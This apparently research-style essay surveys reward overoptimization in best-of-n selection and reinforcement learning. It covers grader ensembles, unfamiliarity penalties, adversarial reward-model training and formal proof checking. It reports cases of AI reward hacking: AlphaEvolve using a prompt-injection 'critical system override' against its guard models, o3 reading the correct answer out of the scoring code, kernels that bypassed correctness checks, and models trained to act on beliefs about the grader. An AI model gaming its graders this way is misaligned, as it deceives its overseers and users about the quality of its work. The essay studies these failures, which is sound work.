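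The two papers conflict less on best-of-n than they seem to. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 64, a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, and reinforcement learning took their models much further. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles did not fully prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning until they added a small KL penalty.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the kind of error each experiment contained. Averaging removes only the errors that graders don't share. If each grader's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ, the average of k graders has an error variance of

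ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

In the earlier example without exploits, best-of-100 with one noisy grader gave an expected true reward of 1.77. Five graders with independent errors would raise that to 2.29. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five graders would raise it to 1.98, and no number of such graders could raise it above 2.05. An exploit that every grader overrates equally would get past any of the three rules. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for training with a KL penalty. As an ensemble with unbiased errors grows, the trained model's performance approaches what training on the true reward would have given, but errors that the graders share remain.

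Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and reward models trained from different seeds may fit such mistakes differently. They also used a neural network trained to predict preferences as the standard for true quality. If that network scored long answers too highly, proxies trained on its labels would learn to do the same, and the experiment would count this as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues could partly check for such shared faults because they used two judges. They measured more decline under reinforcement learning when the judge was a language model that had not seen the preference data than when it was a reward model trained on the same data as the graders.

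Coste and colleagues got the better result even though their proxies all shared one pretrained model, the kind of ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective. The design of the ensembles therefore can't explain the difference in results.

### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

A grader could also mark down any answer unlike those it was trained on. Turner responded to a similar suggestion by arguing that such an alarm becomes part of the grader, so the developers would still need a correct score for every possible plan. He also asked what would happen when a plan fooled the alarm. He objected to Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction on the same grounds, arguing that a wide enough search will find the flaws in an estimate of uncertainty as well as in an estimate of value.

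Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a version of this repair. A reward model converts an answer into lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces a score. They took the numbers from an intermediate layer and trained a second network to predict them, using answers that the base model had written to grade-school math problems. The second network predicts well on answers like these and badly on unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They selected the answer with the highest value of

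proxy score − λ × (prediction error)²

The method reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards an agent for visiting situations it can't predict. The method needs no labels for the answers and takes about as much computation per answer as running the reward model again.

The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

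| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall in accuracy. The paper reports a 15.5% improvement, but this is a relative gain that compares the new method at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. The difference is 9.6 percentage points when both methods use n = 512, and 3.3 points when each uses its best n.

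On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better alone than when combined with the reward model's score. The penalty alone selected the answer that looked most like the base model's ordinary work on grade-school problems. These results are better evidence for ignoring a bad grader than for repairing it.

Part of the gain comes from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a set form, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations that left it out. In one example, it ranked a wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that solution to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say the penalty filters out badly formatted answers, which is useful but easier than detecting bad arithmetic.

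One result from Yu and colleagues gives some support to Turner's worry about the alarm. When they used a larger second network, it predicted the reward model's internal numbers more accurately, but the selected answers were slightly worse. They think the larger network had become too good at predicting unusual answers as well. The method therefore depends on a learned network predicting unusual answers poorly, and nothing guarantees that it will.

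Their theorem covers a milder problem than the one in the table. It assumes that true reward depends on a few features of an answer, that the reward model scores those features correctly but also responds to irrelevant ones, and that all the features are normally distributed. In that setting, ordinary best-of-n gains less than it could, but true reward never falls as n grows. With a suitable penalty, the expected gap between the selected answer and the best candidate stays below a limit that doesn't depend on n.

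The penalty also lowers the scores of good but unusual answers. This matters little in school mathematics, where a familiar method usually works, but it would matter more on a problem that needs a new idea, as in Shah's objection to relying on familiar plans.

### Training the grader on answers that fool it

Wei Dai compared the problem to charity funding. Funders know that some applicants design proposals to appeal to them, and they respond by making their evaluation harder to fool rather than concluding that funding is doomed. Turner agreed that this makes sense in a world that already contains such applicants, but he thought it would be unwise to include them in a system designed from scratch.

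In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. They used this method to attack three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacking answer to an ordinary one while people preferred the ordinary one. The attacks succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively.

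For comparison, a model was trained only to get high scores, for three times as long as it took to get the best results. It fooled the same three reward models in 18% to 24% of cases. In an experiment with a gold reward model, models overtrained in this way often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. So even very large graders have serious faults that a small model can learn to exploit, but training only for high scores seldom led a model to them.

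This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute. Turner's evaluation-child wants high grades and has no wish to do bad work, so it is more like the model trained only for high scores than like the attacker, and that model was much less harmful. But the model didn't reason about the grader as evaluation-child does. The result is also hard to blame on weak graders, because all three reward models were among the best available by the usual benchmark.

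Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the attacking answers to a reward model's training data, marked as worse than ordinary answers, and repeated the process once. After the two rounds, their attack no longer worked. In reinforcement learning, a model trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model experiment, the best quality it reached was only slightly higher, so the new reward model mainly delayed the decline. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

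The attack looks for answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it can find only the faults they don't share. It would miss the shared preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Even if this attack fails, a different one might succeed. The Go programs in the previous section resisted the attacks they had trained against but often lost to new attackers.

In the same paper, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on answers written to exploit one of the models. Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble therefore mostly adds noise until the selection reaches unusual answers.

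*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found benefits in reinforcement learning. A language-model judge preferred answers from models trained with hardened reward models, and the trained models stayed closer to where they started. Stronger adversarial training brought no significant further gain. The benefit may be smaller for best-of-n with an ordinary base model, because correcting a fault in the reward model makes no difference if none of the n answers would have exploited it.

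### Graders that reason before scoring

Some graders write an assessment before giving a score. *Think Twice* (2025) compared them with ordinary reward models, which return only a score, on three benchmarks that test how often a grader prefers the better of two answers. Graders that wrote a short critique did not consistently beat the ordinary reward models. Graders trained to reason at length did better than both when they had more than 14 billion parameters, but one with 7 billion did worse than even the weaker ordinary reward models.

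The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues offer a harder test, because both people and language models judged them. Against the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people identified the attacking answer as worse in 83% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in 71%, and Llama 405B, a general-purpose chat model, in only 24%. But for attacks against the 340-billion-parameter reward model, Llama did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1, 82% to 76%. Each judge had to prefer the same answer whichever order the two appeared in, so some misses may have been inconsistent verdicts.

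Reasoning may therefore help a grader detect some exploits, but these tests use a fixed set of comparisons. They don't measure how well the grader would do if a system drew 10,000 answers and returned the one the grader scored highest. A grader that reasons in words can also be misled by a persuasive argument, which matters more if the generator's answers are designed to persuade it.

### Selecting less hard

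Developers can instead keep the same grader and select less strongly for high scores. Turner considered an agent that picks at random from all plans above a high threshold, and expected many of those plans to be terrible. About quantilizers, he asked what the base distribution would be and whether any cutoff would leave mostly plans that produce diamonds. He had in mind a uniform distribution over all plans, and there may well be no such cutoff for that distribution. Best-of-n has a much better base distribution, since most of what a language model normally writes is at least harmless.

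In soft best-of-n, the chance of returning each of the n answers is proportional to e^(score/λ). If λ is close to zero, this is ordinary best-of-n, and if λ is very large, the choice is almost uniform. A moderate λ gives up some of the gain from the best answers to reduce the chance of returning an overrated one.

This can be a bad trade, because the rule still favors an exploit with a very high score. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 was an exploit with a true reward of −10. Suppose that its proxy score is 6, higher than all but about one in 90,000 ordinary answers, and that n is very large. With λ = 1, the ordinary answers returned have an average true reward of 1, but the system returns an exploit 13% of the time, which lowers the overall average to −0.42. With λ = 2, it returns an exploit 1.5% of the time, but the ordinary answers average 0.5, and the overall average is 0.34.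 Both overall averages are below the 1.11 that ordinary best-of-n reached with n = 26.

Softer rules in general may also have little room to improve on best-of-n. For a given reward, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average score that any method could reach at each KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to that limit throughout. Similarly, Yu and colleagues say that the methods of Khalaf and colleagues improve little on best-of-n because best-of-n already stays close to the base model. They also consider the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues too cautious in practice, although Adam Block is an author of both the Yu and Huang papers.

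The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller n. On GSM8K, stopping at the best n would have raised the reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 79.3%, about four fifths of the gain from the penalty for unfamiliar answers at n = 512. On MATH-500, stopping did better than the reward model with the penalty at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone was clearly better than stopping.

A small n often misses correct answers that the base model rarely produces. If one solution in 100 is correct, ten draws include a correct one only about 10% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 draws. Developers also need examples with known answers to find the best n, as HedgeTune requires, and the best n for one kind of problem may be wrong for another.

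### Stronger generators

The most ambitious fix is to improve the grader along with the actor, so that the grader always stays ahead. It relies on the common observation that judging a plan is easier than making one. Turner replied that this stops being true when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. He saw no reason why making both smarter would help, since a smarter actor also understands the grader better.

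A direct test would vary the strength of the generator and the grader separately and count the errors the grader misses. Existing studies cover only parts of this. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at about the same KL divergence for a small and a larger base model, and Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were less often wrong when they came from stronger models. In translation, however, Kovacs and colleagues found that selecting by a single metric generally did not improve a strong model's output.

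*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the size of the trained model and the design of the reward, and found that neither a larger model nor a better reward was enough alone to prevent reward hacking. Larger models exploited the reward less, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still did so in 11.9% of cases under the better reward. Training that model made 54.9% of the samples worse under the worse reward and 26.4% worse under the better one.

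These studies measure how often errors occur or get through, not how hard each error is to catch. Suppose half of a weak model's answers are wrong, and a grader accepts 10% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. Then one in ten accepted answers is wrong. Now suppose only 10% of a stronger model's answers are wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the grader accepts half of them. About 6% of accepted answers are then wrong, so the user is better off even though each mistake is five times as likely to get through. That advantage would disappear if the stronger model started writing answers to fool the grader.

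Drawing candidates from several language models may also help. *RoBoN* (2025) used four models instead of one. With single models, the accuracy of best-of-n fell at larger n on two sets of math problems, probably because some answers exploited the grader. With four models it fell less, and at n = 64 and n = 256 it was up to 3.4% higher. This might be because an answer that one model habitually writes and the grader overrates is rarer in a mixed sample. The result fits Shah's remark that the safety of a small set of plans depends on where they came from.

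### What counts as a weak grader

The claim that only weak graders fail is true by definition if a weak grader is one that overrates something the search can reach. No experiment could then count against it.

A testable definition of a weak grader has to set the standard before the search begins. Developers could draw pairs of ordinary answers from the base model, have people say which is better, and call a grader weak if it agrees with them less often than people agree with one another. Coste and colleagues put agreement between people at 60% to 75%. If the claim is right, graders above that threshold should be safe at the values of n that developers use, and graders with the same accuracy should fail at about the same point.

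The second prediction fits the evidence poorly. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest graders for Reddit summaries had about the same accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet more than half the time, two graders with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different summaries from the same set of 16. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training raised grader accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but reinforcement learning could continue for two to three times as long before quality declined.

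The first prediction also has exceptions. The single proxies that Coste and colleagues trained agreed with the gold model on 60% to 75% of new pairs, about as often as people agree with one another, but optimizing against them still led to overoptimization. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs that contained a good answer and one altered to exploit common faults. On average, the models scored the good answer higher 68% to 84% of the time, but several did worse than chance on some kinds of alteration. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds than models with 3 and 8 billion.

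Accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reveal these faults because the answers that cause them are rare. In the earlier example, the noisy grader ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Adding the exploits, which make up one answer in 1,000, lowers this only to 74.85% but makes heavy selection worse than no selection. A developer would need about 330,000 labeled pairs to detect the drop in accuracy with reasonable confidence.

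Ordinary accuracy still matters. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with larger proxies and more training data, and a grader that is never wrong can't be exploited. Even a grader that is often wrong can be quite safe at small n, as Eisenstein and colleagues' single graders were. But none of these experiments showed a level of accuracy, short of perfection, above which the failures stopped.

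It would be more useful to measure the grader's accuracy on the answers it ranks highest. Developers could sample as many answers per prompt as they plan to sample in practice, and have people judge the top-ranked ones. This would catch grader faults that the base model's answers trigger fairly often. Developers would have to measure again if they changed the base model or n.

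## What has been seen in working systems

In the experiments so far, the true reward came from an answer key, a panel of people or a gold reward model. A developer who runs best-of-n on users' questions usually has none of these, and learns of an exploit only when somebody checks a winning answer without relying on the reward model. Reports from working systems can therefore prove that a failure happens, but they rarely show how often, and they leave out every exploit that nobody noticed.

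Leading developers select answers with learned scoring models. When Anthropic announced Claude 4 in May 2025, it gave two results for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports similar to SWE-bench Lite. With one attempt per bug, the model fixed 72.7%. It reached 80.2% when the company sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The chosen attempt was then scored on the benchmark's hidden tests, so the gain was not just a rise in the proxy score. But the announcement didn't give the number of attempts, and a single best-of-n result can't show when more attempts would stop helping.

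### AlphaEvolve and its scoring programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches much harder than this. It keeps a collection of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the best-scoring ones. An ordinary program supplied by the user runs and scores the new versions, and the best of them become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. In most of their runs, each evolved program searched for an answer within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best found so far, rather than writing one out directly. A single call to the language model could therefore lead to tests of millions of candidates, far more than in any of the best-of-n experiments above.

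According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the search slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. It also placed 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had suspected that this was possible but had failed to do it in many months of trying. Anyone can check such arrangements without knowing how the search found them.

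Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in their verification code. Some exploits were degenerate solutions, and others relied on scoring that was too forgiving of approximate answers.

The first problem they tried was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The scoring program estimated the overlap numerically, and the search always ended up with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. To see how this can happen, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else gets an estimated area of 1, although its true area is 0. A person would almost never write down such a function, but a search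 that keeps whatever scores highest will move toward one.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly dealt with such faults by changing what the search could submit or how exactly the program scored it.

| Task | Weak point in the scoring | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Function that overlaps with its shifted copies | Numerical estimates of integrals | Allow only step functions with steps of fixed width (proposed for a future attempt) |
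| Function that stays positive beyond the smallest possible distance | Rounding errors in a fast check | A slower check with exact fractions |
| Points and lines that meet as often as possible | Rounding errors in deciding whether a point is on a line | Allow only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts |
| Largest object that fits around two corners in three dimensions | Errors that build up over thousands of geometric operations | Move the object in very small steps and count only the parts proven to stay inside the corridor |

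The remedy for the first task works because the area under a step function is a simple sum, so there is no estimate to exploit. Restricting the points to whole-number coordinates rules out some arrangements of points and lines. In general, these remedies require researchers to know exactly what they want to measure, so exact fractions can't replace a reward model's estimate of good advice.

A strange result can be a real discovery rather than an exploit. In one problem about polynomials, the researchers thought they knew every pair of constants for which an inequality holds, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding counterexamples for all the other pairs. For some of those pairs, it found none. When the researchers looked at the polynomials it had found, they realized they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions, that the roots add up to zero. They conjectured two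 new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. If they had discarded every surprising result as a probable exploit, they would have missed this discovery.

In another case the score was accurate but measured too little. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered cell. The prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for a grid of any size, but the researchers scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. The researchers tested one of them on other sizes, and it did well on some and badly on others. The scoring program made no mistakes on the tilings it checked, so a more precise check of the same sizes would not have helped.

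AlphaEvolve is the closest of these systems to Turner's argmax over all plans, because it searches very widely and keeps whatever scores highest. As Turner would expect, it found exploits, but the researchers could repair many of the graders and still get new results. Their paper reports on all 67 problems, including the failures, so it is better evidence than a collection of striking cases. However, it doesn't give the number of runs that ended in an exploit.

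### Code that skipped the work

The researchers on the AlphaEvolve project found the exploits themselves, but the startup Sakana AI announced results in February 2025 before it had found an exploit. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company said these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

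Outside users soon failed to reproduce the gains. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana then acknowledged that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory fault in its test code. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, describes some kernels as bogus and others as impressive, so the episode doesn't show that the whole method failed.

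Ranking by speed makes this kind of fault especially damaging. A program that does no work is faster than any program that does, so if such a kernel passes the correctness check, the search will rank it above every kernel that does the computation. A check that judges nearly all kernels correctly can therefore still let the wrong one win. The exploit was easy to expose because the kernels were public and anyone with the right chip could time them, whereas a user who receives medical or legal advice has no such test.

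Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often gains of this kind are real in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026). They had agents based on three leading models improve code repeatedly while receiving a proxy score, then tested the results on tasks the agents had not seen. On KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks, 73.8% of the optimizations raised the proxy score without a real gain. On ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design, the share was 46.8%. These figures count every gain that failed to carry over, whether the code cheated or fit the visible tests too closely, so they aren't rates of deliberate exploitation. They do show that the CUDA Engineer's problem was neither rare nor limited to one company's test code.

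### Proofs that a program checks

Searching against a formal proof checker avoids most of these problems. Lean, a language for writing mathematics, has one. Unless the checker has a bug, every proof it accepts is a valid proof of the formal statement. A system can therefore generate a million attempts and return any that passes. Its success rate equals its coverage, and more search never makes the result worse.

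Georgiev and colleagues used such a checker on the problem of finding the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction. Google's reasoning system Deep Think wrote a proof of its size, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned this into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, Deep Think's argument used more advanced mathematics, the theory of elliptic curves. AlphaProof could not formalize it, so the researchers had to check it by hand. The strongest grader was therefore available only for the easier result, whose proof relied entirely on mathematics already in Lean's library.

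The checker can't tell whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct formal version is

for every N, there is a prime p such that p > N **and** p + 2 is prime

A small slip gives a different statement:

for every N, there is a prime p such that **if** p > N, **then** p + 2 is prime

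The second version is trivial. The prime p = 3 satisfies it for every N, because 3 + 2 = 5 is prime. A search would find a proof at once, and the checker would correctly accept it, but the proof would establish nothing about how many twin primes there are.

If people write the statement and read it carefully, the search has no influence over this kind of error. It does if the system translates the problem into formal language itself and keeps whichever version it can prove. The system is then selecting among translations, which nothing grades, rather than among proofs, which the grader checks reliably. Suppose 5% of its translations contain a mistake that makes the statement easy to prove, and the system cannot prove the intended theorem. It would return a misleading proof 5% of the time with one translation and 92% of the time with 50 independent translations.

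This gap is narrower than the one in a reward model. A formal statement may be a few lines long even when its proof takes thousands, so a mathematician can examine the statement before the search begins. The Olympiad problem above had the same gap between what people asked for and what the program scored, and it was also visible in the setup. But the approach works only for goals that people can state exactly. Turner's concession that some graders are safe to maximize had the same limit.

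### When the generator takes the grader into account

In these systems the search selects candidates by score, but the score sometimes also influences what the language model writes. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in an experiment with a logic puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, another always lies, and a third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which, and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks the questions, and cheap language models played the guards. The score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

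Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It scored only $83, because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on questions such as whether they would say "yes" if asked something else. AlphaEvolve tried clearer wording, which raised the score to $94. It then explicitly proposed prompt injection, which means writing text that overrides a language model's instructions. The final version scored the full $110. It announced a "critical system override", ordered the guard to tell the truth and asked whether the $110 was behind Door B.

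With guards who follow the rules, only one of the three would answer that last question truthfully. A bad strategy therefore scored higher than a perfect one. This exploit differs from the tidy but wrong solution to the pen problem because the generator saw its scores, identified the weak component and wrote a message to manipulate it. It is a small example of what Turner expected from a smart agent that can submit free text. However, the setting was artificial, and the task already required AlphaEvolve to send messages to the models whose replies determined its score.

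Feedback from a grader can also cause trouble without any selection or any plan to cheat. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a language model revise college application essays using feedback from another copy, which scored each draft from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested changes. This went on for five rounds, with only one draft per round. The 23 original essays were written by people, and three human annotators rated each version without seeing the earlier ones.

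When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the drafts, its scores rose well above the annotators' ratings and stayed high, while the annotators' ratings fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. When GPT-4 did both, its scores were still inflated, but the annotators also thought the later drafts were improving. This is some evidence that the problem is less severe with stronger models, though it comes from two models and one task.

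Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge share blind spots, so that the essay drifts toward text that both misjudge. But when they showed the essays to another copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. That copy has the same blind spots, so it should also have overrated the essays if shared blind spots were the main cause. The judge's errors seem to have come from the shared conversation, perhaps because it suggested that each revision would be better.

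Another result fits this only partly. When the author and judge received different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant, even when the judge received more of the history. With 23 essays in each condition, a moderate gap would have been hard to detect. It is still fairly clear that developers should not use the model that guides the revisions as the only judge of the final draft, and even a fresh copy of it may do much better.

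### Models that reason about how they are graded

Best-of-n sampling from a base model that isn't aiming for a high grade can't test Turner's other design, the agent motivated by the grade. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limit, warning that their experiments probably did not capture adversarial effects. Evidence about models that take their grader into account comes mostly from systems trained by reinforcement learning.

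*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes an attempt by OpenAI's o3 at a task much like the CUDA Engineer's. The model had to write a fast kernel, and the scoring code compared the kernel's output with a correct answer. The program that o3 wrote searched the running scoring code for the correct answer, which that code had already computed, and returned it. No outer search had selected this attempt from thousands. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs. If every run had that same chance of an exploit, best-of-2 would include at least one on about half of all tasks.

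A model that exploits a grader may not be seeking a high grade. It may have learned a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, that doesn't depend on how the result will be scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to measure whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior.

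They started with two ways of writing the same loop in Python. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward the first style, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the second. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = (share of programs in the first style when the grader is said to reward it) − (share in the first style when the grader is said to reward the second)

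If the first copy used the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy used it in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The grader and the leadership must prefer different styles because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's preference on the assumption that its users share it.

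Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a capabilities-only training run for o3, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The gaps stayed comparatively small when the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the developer. The researchers also tested honesty with tasks the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Late in training, the model's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

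To check the method, they tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit their scoring. In one of these, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 86 points, up from 33 in the unmodified model. The rise suggests that the test detects what it should. The unmodified model's gap is also notable, because nobody had trained that model specifically to exploit graders.

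This is the most direct evidence so far that training can produce something like Turner's evaluation-child. In one test, a model saw a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The user had asked for an odd number, but the model reasoned that it should give an even one and answered 4. However, the definition covers any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, whether it values approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else. The main results come from unreleased stages of one training run and from models that had just been given many documents about graders, so they don't show how often a released model behaves this way.

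Anthropic has looked for similar reasoning while training its own models. Højmark and colleagues cite its report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the rates of such reasoning as significant. It reports that the model doesn't always put this reasoning into words, and that awareness of a grader increases during training and is lower in ordinary use.

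The rate depends heavily on the task. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the same document, reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was especially easy to exploit. In 6% of episodes, the model was looking to exploit the grader. Awareness alone is harmless and may even be useful, since a person who knows how an exam is marked can still answer honestly. The 6% is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model as the generator in best-of-n. If every answer had an independent 6% chance of being an attempt to exploit the grader, ten draws would include at least one such attempt 46% of the time. The proofs about best-of-n would still hold at that rate, but they would guarantee very little.

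Reasoning about oversight can also affect a model's behavior without leading to an exploit. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a broad class of such reasoning. One example is a model that follows its instructions because a monitor might catch a violation, even if its reasoning never addresses whether it is in a test. Its answers would score well and might be good, but developers could not rely on them without a monitor.

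In August 2026, METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.
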